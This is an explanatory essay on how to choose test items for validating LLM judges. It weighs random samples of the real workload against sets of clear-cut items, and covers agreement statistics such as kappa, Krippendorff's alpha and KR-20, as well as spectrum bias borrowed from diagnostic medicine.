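# Mixing clear, borderline and edge-case items when testing LLM judges

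## What a judge benchmark measures, and three kinds of item

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that scores, labels or compares texts by written rules. These rules are called a rubric, or a codebook among social scientists who sort texts into categories. Developers use judges to grade chatbots' answers, summaries and medical conversations, and political scientists similarly use language models to code speeches and news reports. Using models can save money and time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sent 129,770 scoring requests to five judges and had the results within a day, for $237. One person spending a minute on each request would need more than 2,000 hours.

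Before relying on such scores, developers compare them with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators choose a reference set, and several people rate each item. The evaluators pool those ratings into one label per item, usually the majority or the median. The judge rates the same items, and the evaluators compute how often its ratings match the pooled labels. If the match is good, they use the judge on its workload, meaning all the items it will score in actual use.

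Small projects often replace the panel with one expert. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, describes a case at the software company Honeycomb. An expert passed or failed queries that an AI tool had written and explained each decision. These explanations were worked into the judge's instructions, and after three rounds the judge agreed with the expert more than 90% of the time.

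The meaning of a score like 90% depends on the items used to test the judge. Suppose a judge matches people on 96% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. The same judge will score about 92% on a reference set where one item in ten is hard, and 78% on a set where half the items are hard.

### Clear items, boundary items and edge cases

A company might want its chatbot to be candid about uncertainty. A judge scores each answer's candor from 1 to 5, and 3 or more passes. An answer that presents a doubtful claim as fact earns a 1. An answer that admits doubt and gives the user some idea of where the doubt lies earns a 3. To earn a 5, an answer must separate what is known from what is not and explain how much the difference matters. A user asks whether a fifteen-year-old boiler will last another winter.

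A clear item is a typical example of its score, and trained people agree on that score without discussion. For example, they all give "Yes, it will last the winter" a 1. A clear pass would be an answer explaining that age alone can't settle the question, that the condition of the heat exchanger matters more, and that a service would reveal that condition.

Two careful readers might give different scores to the answer "It should get through another winter, though older boilers do sometimes break down." One gives it a 3 because it includes a warning that the boiler may fail. The other gives it a 2 because the warning would apply to any old boiler. Neither has misread the rubric. This is a boundary item, one close to the line between two scores, where careful people disagree. A five-point scale has four such lines, and only the one between 2 and 3 affects whether an answer passes. An answer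 that splits readers between 4 and 5 is a boundary item for the score but a clear item for the pass mark, so whoever builds the reference set has to decide which line matters.

Exam programs used this difference well before LLM judges existed. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, trains scorers for its national assessment on practice papers. The more straightforward papers are usually in the first practice set and the challenging ones in the second.

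"Edge case" is a more ambiguous term because it covers two things that need different treatment. It can mean an answer at the end of the scale, such as "I can't be certain about anything. Boilers differ, winters differ, and whatever I tell you may be wrong." This answer admits as much doubt as possible but tells the user nothing useful, so a scorer has to choose between the rubric's literal wording and its purpose.

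It can also mean an answer that the rubric's writers hardly foresaw, such as "I'm not able to advise on heating equipment. Please contact a registered engineer." This refusal makes no claim about the boiler, so it has no uncertainty to state or hide. People who score it have to invent a rule, and they may well invent different ones. Fixing this takes a new line in the rubric rather than more careful reading. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, has such a line for one of its measures. If the judge and the human both mark a response as ineligible for a score, that counts as a match.

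In practice people also use "edge case" for borderline items. Honeycomb's expert said the judge's written reasons showed him he "wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". These sound like borderline items, though a gap in the rubric would also make an expert inconsistent.

### The line, the cut and the margin

As a simple model, we can place every answer on a line from least to most candid. The rubric cuts this line where a score of 2 becomes a 3, and an answer's margin is its distance from that cut. Clear items have wider margins than boundary items.

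Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use this model to compare judges with people. They treat each score as a reading from a hidden continuous scale that several cuts divide into 1, 2, 3 and so on. In their worked example, which uses simulated data, a researcher and a judge each mark the same 100 answers out of 10. In the fitted model, the judge's marks are lower on the hidden scale than the researcher's, so the judge is stricter. This is equivalent to the judge having its cuts further along the line.

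Judges also differ in how sharply they separate answers on either side of a cut. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, capture this with a formula from educational testing that dates from 1969. For the pass mark in the boiler example it reads:

P(score ≥ 3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the answer's position, b is the cut, and a is the sharpness. The margin is the gap between θ and b. With a sharpness of 2, the formula gives these chances of a pass:

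| Distance above the cut | Chance of a pass | Chance if the cut moves up by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 88% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The same small change in severity takes 23 points off the answers nearest the cut and half a point off the answer furthest from it.

Edge cases show the limits of this model. If the line measures how much doubt an answer admits, the answer made only of caveats is far beyond the cut and should be easy to judge. When people disagree about it, they are probably using two different lines, one for how much doubt the answer admits and one for how usefully it does so. The refusal has no position on either line. People and judges may also place the same answer differently, so an answer that is clear to every human reader can still be close to the cut for the judge. Choi and colleagues allow for this by estimating positions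 once from people's scores and once from the judge's, then comparing the two sets.

### Three ways to locate a boundary item

Nobody can observe the hidden line, so evaluators have to infer which items have narrow margins.

The oldest method is to look for disagreement among people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They used two people's labels to sort the texts, counting a text as clear if the two agreed and ambiguous if they disagreed, and kept the third person's label for testing the models. This method needs several people per item, and it can miss boundary items when each person must pick a single option, because two raters who find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable may happen to choose the same one. Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest asking raters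 to tick every option they consider reasonable, which lets even one rater flag a boundary item.

Disagreement among models is cheaper to collect. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 language models on the same texts and measured their disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that assigned the label. A unanimous panel gives 0, a 12–1 split gives 0.14, and a 7–6 split gives just under the maximum of 0.5.

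One can also work from a single judge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it produces one, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, read those probabilities directly. A value near 0.5 means a narrow margin for that judge. They also warn that a mean near 0.5 across a panel can come from judges that are all close to even or from judges that confidently favour opposite answers.

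An evaluator without access to the probabilities can run the judge several times on each item and count how often the verdict flips. This works badly at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely output, so a judge that gives its verdict a 51% probability looks as steady as one that gives it 99%. Han and Kim found almost no run-to-run disagreement in Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, and a rate of 0.246 in GPT-6 Luna on a set of news summaries. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends temperature 0 and aims for no variation. That is sensible for a judge in daily use, but it removes the flips that would have shown which items are near the boundary.

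Nothing in these definitions guarantees that people, panels and single judges will pick out the same items.

### How to measure agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the pooled label. Chrome for Developers suggests a target such as 85%. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it is easily inflated when most items have the same label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, one question was whether a response described its own work faithfully. The judge matched the human labels on 102 of 105 responses, or 97%, but it had labelled every response faithful and so missed all three unfaithful ones.

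Chance-corrected measures are meant to discount this kind of empty success. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies one of them, Cohen's kappa, to LLM judges. Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of matches and Pₑ is the rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. For those 105 responses, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 97%, so kappa is zero.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so accuracy is 60% and Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so two labels drawn at random differ with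 probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

Alpha also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scores. For evenly spaced scores it squares the differences, so if people gave a 1, a judge's 5 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 2. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example in which a model scored ten students' study goals from 0 to 2 for specificity. It matched the experts on three and scored the other seven exactly one point too high, which gives an alpha of 0.222. Errors that all run in this direction suggest a lenient judge with misplaced cutoffs between scores, more than a confused one. Revising the instructions eventually raised alpha to 0.894.

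Chance-corrected agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. Nakamura and colleagues agreed with one another on 90% of texts when judging whether a text concerned commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.372, and on 88% when judging whether it concerned fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.734. Texts on commercial issues were rare in the sample, so most of the matches were on "no". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason, since its validation sets are skewed by design, and reports raw agreement along with two coefficients that are less sensitive to skew. This is a fair way to describe how often raters agree, but it can't make up for missing cases. With three unfaithful responses in 105, no coefficient will establish whether a judge can spot one. The hamel.dev guide favors measuring the two kinds of error separately, by counting how many of the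 judge's "fail" verdicts were right and how many of the true failures it caught.

It is better to compare these numbers with the agreement between people than with a perfect score. *Judge's Verdict* reports an average kappa of 0.801 between people and treats a judge as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of that average. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give way when users push back, had a much harder labelling task. Two people reached only 0.395 on a shared set of 30 items, and the judge reached 0.405 to 0.469 with people on the same items. In the wider sample, most disagreements were near the boundary of partly giving way, and raters rarely split between full resistance and full surrender.

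### Four views on which items to choose

The hamel.dev guide recommends a representative sample, so that the score estimates how well the judge will do on its real workload. Others want only clear items, where a wrong verdict is plainly the judge's error. Han and Kim screened their judges this way on 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. Nakamura and colleagues start with a small random sample, then devote most of the human effort to boundary items, which they find by looking for texts on which the models disagree. Chrome for Developers recommends a deliberate mix, for example ten good answers and twenty failures, some obvious and some subtle.

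## The case for a random sample of the judge's real workload

A team about to have a judge score 10,000 answers can estimate how many verdicts will be right by drawing 200 of the answers at random and having people label them. The judge's accuracy on the 200 is usually within about four percentage points of its accuracy on all 10,000. The answers need not all have the same chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, require only a probability sample, in which every item has some chance of selection and the evaluator knows what that chance is.

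Many labelled sets fail this condition. In a live product, a conversation often reaches a human grader because a user complained, a filter flagged it or a reviewer happened to notice it, and nobody can estimate those probabilities. Picking "difficult" items by hand has the same flaw. For one test set in its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well, and it states that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. Such a set is useful for tracking progress, but its difficulty is relative to the models OpenAI had at the time.

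Even a mild bias in selecting items distorts the measured accuracy, and adding more labels doesn't correct it. The judge in the earlier example, which is right on 96% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, has a true accuracy of 92.4% when one item in ten is hard. If an evaluator unknowingly picks hard items at twice the normal rate, 18% of the test set is hard and the measured accuracy is about 89.5%. With 100 items, the 95% interval extends six points either way and still includes the true accuracy, but with 10,000 items it extends only 0.6 points and excludes it.

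Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which users rated every response, so the true averages are known. They selected responses that users had rejected about twice as often as other responses, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only 0.029, but the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals included the true value far less than 95% of the time. An evaluator can't detect this bias from the labels alone, because that requires information about the unlabelled responses.

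A random sample also lets the evaluator correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 10,000 answers, and its pass rate on the 200 random ones is six percentage points higher than the human pass rate. Subtracting six points gives an estimate of 74% for the whole workload. This works however bad the judge is, though a bad judge improves the estimate only slightly. On PRISM, Kawano and colleagues used a judge whose scores correlated at only 0.40 with users' ratings, and a version of this correction reduced the typical error from 2.51 to 2.42 points on a 100-point scale. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies a related method to judges with deliberate faults, including a shared failure on about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid because they depended on randomly chosen human checks rather than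 on the judges' accuracy.

Some evidence also suggests that forecasts based on real traffic are more accurate than those based on hard test cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations through new models to predict how often they would misbehave after release. The replays gave more accurate forecasts than a set of challenging prompts in all four comparisons where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This evidence is limited because there were only four comparisons, and they tested forecasts of a chatbot's behavior rather than a judge's accuracy.

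Random sampling is still uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 17.1% used random or stratified sampling, while 27.0% used convenience samples. One obstacle is that user conversations are private, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, so outside evaluators generally can't see the workload they would need to sample.

### Two studies that kept a random sample separate

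In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails about software projects under review at the Apache Software Foundation. The labels covered six themes, such as whether an email commented on the quality of a project's mentors. They first tested the model on 120 expert-labelled emails, a set they had built to contain many positive cases. F1, which combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across the themes.

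They then ran the model on all the emails and checked 60 of its positive labels per theme. Between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the theme. Mentoring had the highest error rate, although its F1 had earlier been 0.83. Because the earlier sets did not reflect how common each theme was, the researchers drew 150 new passages at random, and F1 for mentoring fell to 0.55.

Factors other than the choice of items may also have contributed to that fall. The researchers had since tightened their rules, so that an email merely debating a criterion no longer counted. This change explains little of the fall for mentoring, where most of the errors were plain misreadings of the definition. But the 120 emails included only about eight positive cases on mentoring, so the original 0.83 was a rough figure. The enrichment was also uneven. Emails about compliance with Apache's policies made up 15% of the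 enriched set but 29% of the random one, even under the stricter rules.

Even 150 random passages contained only about six on mentoring, so Dunivin and colleagues combined them with the 60 checked positives. The random passages show how common a theme is and how often the model reports it, and the checked positives show how often those reports are right. If the model reports a theme in 5% of passages and half its reports are right, then 2.5% of all passages are correct finds. If the theme occurs in 4% of passages, the model has missed it in 1.5%. Combining the samples makes the estimate of false alarms much steadier, but it helps less with missed cases because the 4% still comes from about six passages.

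Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage in *The As-If Machine*. They studied whether writing a personal story with an AI changes people's views on policy, and used GPT-4.1 mini to find participants whose written feedback showed their minds were already made up. The model found this in 10.3% of responses, so 200 random responses would have contained only about 20 such cases. The researchers instead drew 100 at random and used labels from a draft of the model's instructions to choose another 100, made up of 55 flagged responses and 45 unflagged ones.

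Choosing items by the model's own label can inflate its agreement with people. If the draft flagged about 10% of responses, a flagged response was roughly eleven times as likely to enter the second hundred as an unflagged one. Cases that the model had overlooked were among the unflagged responses, so few of them got in. The researchers therefore reported the random hundred separately:

| Pair | Kappa, all 200 | Kappa, random 100 | Raw agreement, all 200 | Raw agreement, random 100 |
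|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 | 96% | 95% |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 91.5% | 93% |
| Rater A and rater B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 92.5% | 96% |

The model's kappa fell mostly because positive cases were rare among the random responses. Even if the model had matched rater A on 96% of them, as it did on the full set, kappa would have been only 0.77. There is also a slight sign of inflation, because the two people agreed noticeably more often on the random responses without a matching rise in the model's agreement with them. But with only 9 to 13 positive cases per rater, the 95% interval for kappa between the model and rater A runs from 0.39 to 0.93.

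### Why reliability figures from different sets can't be compared

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, depends on the mix of items. Suppose a judge is one point off on half its items. If the correct scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, alpha is about 0.87. If half the correct scores are 2 and half are 3, and the judge mistakes one for the other half the time, alpha is about 0. The errors are the same size in both sets, but in the second they are as large as the differences between the items.

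Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes the point with a coefficient called KR-20, which exam designers have used since 1937. It applies when a judge checks each answer against a list of K elements and marks each one present or absent:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

Here p is the share of answers credited with a given element, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. If some answers have nearly every element and others almost none, s² is large and so is KR-20. If the answers are all about equally good, KR-20 is close to 0. The formula doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with the right ones.

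Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-element checklist, and so knew which elements each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them and was wrong on 4.72% of the elements. KR-20 was 0.5223 when computed from its verdicts and 0.5231 when computed from the correct ones. The close match is partly luck. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again.

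In simulations, Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20, a measure of reliability, went from 0.01 to 0.68. A simulated judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.451 on one set, while a judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a more varied set. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues' rule of taking a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. They use a different reliability measure, but it also depends on how varied the scored samples are.

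A few items can have the same effect on agreement between people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. When one answer at a time was left out, the examiners' alpha ranged from 0.23 to 0.49. Without three contested answers it was 0.73, close to the models' 0.79. If the examiners' agreement were used as the standard for a judge, that standard would depend heavily on whether those three answers were included.

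The balance of labels also differs between benchmarks, so the same raw agreement can give different values of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 judges, found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 on a set where chance agreement is 50%.

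These coefficients don't carry over to other workloads even when the sample is random, but random sampling ties them to a definite population, so two judges tested on random samples of the same workload can be compared fairly. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the correct scores and the judge's two error rates beside any coefficient. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones, and those rates are far more useful to a developer than its coefficient of 0.52.

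### Five disputed items in a hundred

The main objection to random sampling is that it yields too few disputed items, which are the ones people most want to know about. If people would disagree on 5% of the workload, a random sample of 100 items contains five disputed ones on average, and about one such sample in eight contains two or fewer. If the judge matches the majority on three out of five disputed items, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such items runs from 15% to 95%.

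The overall score won't reveal that a judge does poorly on disputed items. If 5% of the items are disputed, a judge that is right on 96% of the undisputed items and 60% of the disputed ones has an overall accuracy of 94.2%. If it gets only 20% of the disputed items right, its accuracy is 92.2%. A random sample of 100 items has an uncertainty of nearly five points either way, so it can't reliably tell these two judges apart.

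Real reference sets are sometimes smaller than this. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers and found samples as small as 50 posts out of 68,000. A common kind of item can look rare in a small set. Dunivin and colleagues found few emails in their development set that debated a criterion without applying it, and treated them as edge cases. Such emails were common in the full collection, accounting for 17% of the positive labels they checked for policy compliance. Because of this scarcity, Fang and colleagues advise balancing a reference set across labels or score ranges.

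Disputed items that are rare in a random sample are also rare in use, so defenders of random sampling can argue that they have little effect on average accuracy. But 5% of 10,000 answers is still 500 verdicts, and many of them may decide whether an answer passes. A better defense is to draw a larger sample. Estimating accuracy on disputed items to within ten points takes about 96 of them, which at 5% means about 1,920 random items. Three raters would have to read all 1,920, because nobody knows which items are disputed until several people have rated them. At a minute per rating, that would take 96 hours.

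A quicker option is to keep the 100 random items and add about 91 disputed ones from elsewhere in the workload. With three raters, this takes under ten hours if someone can identify the disputed items in advance. If only one candidate in three turns out to be disputed, the team has to label about 270 candidates, and the total rises to 18 or 19 hours. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a similar division of labor, in which a model rates everything and people concentrate on the kinds of items where the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

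The supplement also brings back the selection problem. If a panel of models nominates the candidates, items that divide people but not models will rarely appear. Selecting items at random within the supplement can keep the overall estimate valid. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does this, using a risk score to raise an item's chance of selection but never as its label. If the team doesn't know each item's chance of selection, it has to report the added items separately from the overall accuracy figure.

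## The case for using only items with a clear answer

A random sample includes some answers that people score differently, and a mismatch between the judge's score and the human label is hard to interpret on those answers. Suppose the pooled label for "It should get through another winter, though older boilers do sometimes break down" is a 3, and the judge gives it a 2. The judge may have misapplied the rubric, or it may have given the same score as a reasonable minority of people. But if it gives a 3 to "Yes, it will last the winter", it is wrong. An evaluator who tests only on clear items can count every mismatch as an error.

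Doubtful labels also shrink the measured gap between good and bad judges. Suppose each person comparing two answers picks the worse one with probability e, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites an agreement rate of 63% for MT-Bench, which corresponds to an e of about 0.25. Against labels from one such person, a judge that is right 95% of the time would score 73%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 65%, so the 15-point gap between them would shrink to eight. If people agreed 94% of the time, the gap would be 14 points.

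Zeng and colleagues found that judges built from different models and prompts scored much the same on three older test sets, but that stronger models and prompts scored higher than weaker ones on pairs with an objectively better answer. Those pairs were also designed to mislead, which would have widened the differences in scores anyway.

A set of clear items can also be small. A judge that is right on only 80% of such items has about a 1 in 800 chance of getting all 30 right, the number in Han and Kim's screening set. If a judge labels "Yes, it will last the winter" as a candid answer, there is no point in testing it on subtler ones.

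### How benchmarks secure their labels

LLMBar, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, has 419 instructions, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. For 100 of them, the researchers took pairs from existing collections and discarded or rewrote any pair without an objectively better answer. They built the other 319 to mislead a judge. In the most common method, they found two similar instructions, had a weak model answer the first, and paired its answer with a more polished one written for the second by a stronger source. The judge has to pick the answer that fits the first instruction, even though it is less polished. The researchers discarded candidate pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand.

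Two researchers who hadn't written the items judged each pair. They agreed on 18 of 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of 60 misleading ones, so the misleading pairs were about as clear to people as the ordinary ones. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the ordinary pairs but 73.1% on the misleading ones. The best prompt raised its score on the misleading pairs to 82.8%.

An item can therefore be clear to people and still be hard for a judge. We can use the line-and-cut model to explain why by replacing the distance from a cut with the gap between two answers. Suppose one answer is 3 units better at following the instruction, and the other is 4 units more polished. For a person who ignores polish, the gap is 3. For a judge that gives polish half as much weight as following the instruction, the gap is 3 − 2 = 1, and with a sharpness of 2 the judge picks the right answer 88% of the time. If the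 judge gives polish full weight, the gap is −1 and it is right only 12% of the time. In the boiler example, the tempting answer might be three well-organised paragraphs about heat exchangers, ending with a promise that the boiler will last the winter.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used answer keys instead of human agreement to label the items in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, and math and coding problems several times each. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time and made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is right. The labels are certain, but these aren't clear items like the boiler examples, since many people would struggle to say which answer is right.

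GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge on JudgeBench's pairs, and the best model in the study, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its two verdicts conflicted, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. In *VERA* (2026), trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters still scored only 57.2% and 62.1%. JudgeBench also largely measures whether a model can solve the problems itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them, close to its score as a judge. A low score would therefore be a serious warning about using a model to judge math answers, but weaker evidence about how well it judges candor.

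*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses several kinds of labels in one benchmark of 1,865 prompts. It mainly tests reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, but it also works for LLM judges. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The "ties" prompts have several right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow, and a judge should rank all of them above the wrong ones.

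| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers secured the labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree; people made spot checks | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked each answer | 61.9% |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote, then a check of every item by hand | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | A model applied a rubric, then people checked every item | 88.1% |
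| Focus | 495 | A model wrote off-topic answers to order; people checked the method | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote and checked the items, with help from AI | 81.1% |

Gemini did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", even though a simple program can verify those labels conclusively. The factuality labels are less certain, because if both labelling models make the same mistake, a judge that gets it right loses a point. As of mid-2025, Gemini averaged 79.5% across the six domains, and the best reward model reached 84.1%.

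*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gets its labels by planting errors. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation, such as a contradiction, an invented answer or a needless refusal. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The researchers rated 21 judges on an Elo scale, as used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points, GPT-5.5 had 1867, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. These ratings imply that Gemini would have a 91% chance of getting a pair right if gpt-oss-20b had a 1% chance.

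Even planted flaws don't guarantee a clear label. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 random pairs by hand, they found 17 with an ambiguous or wrong label, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest, so they dropped the hardest 5% of pairs from the published set. This removes bad labels, but also some of the items that best separate strong judges. In this case, the ranking was almost identical with those pairs included.

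An item's difficulty also depends on which model wrote it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench's pairs from GPT-4o, but only 44.8% on pairs that Tan and colleagues made from its own correct and incorrect answers. In RankJudge, by contrast, both models ranked higher on pairs they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own pairs and seventh on Claude Opus 4.7's, while Opus ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. Models are apparently better at spotting flaws they inserted on request than mistakes they made while trying to answer correctly.

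Strong models can also miss definite errors in a long text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested models on Hard2Verify, a benchmark for finding faulty steps in written reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and missed more than a third of the faulty steps.

### The spectrum effect

The main objection to using only clear items comes from medicine. In 1978 the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein explained that promising diagnostic tests often did worse once doctors began to use them because the developers had tried them on a different mix of people. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a study that recruits ill and healthy people separately tends to get patients who are plainly ill and volunteers who are plainly well. Doctors, however, order tests for people whose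 condition is in doubt. The resulting difference in accuracy is called spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the inflation in a review of 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. It was three times as high in studies with separate ill and healthy groups as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test that correctly classifies 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, the ratio is 4 / 0.25, or 16. Tripling it to 48 would make the same test look about 87% accurate in both groups.

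Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) produced the effect deliberately in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They ran several antibody tests on blood samples from 856 residents of a German county and compared the results with a laboratory measure of how well each sample blocked the virus. Then they removed the 241 samples with intermediate values on that measure and recalculated the results. One test's sensitivity, the share of truly positive samples it detects, rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, and another's from 89.2% to 98.2%. The share of truly negative samples that these tests identified was already about 99% and barely changed.

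Removing the intermediate samples also made it harder to choose between tests. Across all the samples, two tests made by Roche had sensitivities of 97.2% and 93.9%. Across only the clear-cut samples, the figures were 99.5% and 100%, so the test that was less sensitive overall scored slightly higher.

The size of the effect varies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change after leaving out four studies that had recruited people with no suspected disease. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

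The same thing happens to an LLM judge when evaluators remove the items closest to the cut. Take two judges whose cuts are both in the right place, one with a sharpness of 2 and the other with a sharpness of 4. Suppose half the workload has a wide margin, 30% a moderate one and 20% a narrow one. The formula for the chance of a pass gives these accuracies:

| Margin | Share of workload | Sharpness 2 | Sharpness 4 |
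|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 30% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Whole workload | 100% | 89% | 94% |

Both judges look nearly perfect on the items with a wide margin. A test set of 200 such items would probably show no difference between them, although one makes almost twice as many errors as the other in actual use.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 60 versions of an LLM judge mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions. The versions combined ten models with different prompts and reasoning settings, and each could refer to the correct answer. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The researchers used the majority verdict as the label for these 553 answers and labelled the remaining 47 by hand.

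The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or 21 errors each. They score 100% on the 429 unanimous answers by construction, even if their shared verdict is wrong. On each of the 124 near-unanimous answers, between one and six of the 60 versions disagreed with the label, which adds up to an average of 2 to 12 errors per judge. That leaves 9 to 19 errors on the 47 disputed answers, for an accuracy of roughly 60% to 82%. An evaluator who kept only the unanimous answers would have seen none of these errors.

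This inflation depends on the clear items being easy for the judge. If a benchmark has many tempting wrong answers, the judge's score may be lower than its accuracy on the workload. GPT-4 scored 73.1% on LLMBar's misleading pairs and 93.5% on its ordinary pairs, so the lower score would be a poor forecast for a workload more like the ordinary pairs.

### A minimum requirement

Defenders of clear items can reply that they report the score as a minimum requirement, not a forecast. A judge has to get nearly all the clear items right before anyone considers using it. The score is still accurate for the items it covers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* mentions a similar argument for saying "spectrum effect" instead of "spectrum bias", because a result from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group.

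Malik and colleagues describe good benchmark scores for reward models as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They trained chatbots with 17 reward models, and the reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good chatbots. Some high-scoring reward models produced worse chatbots, mainly because they had been trained from a different starting model than the chatbot. The benchmark was a better guide when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

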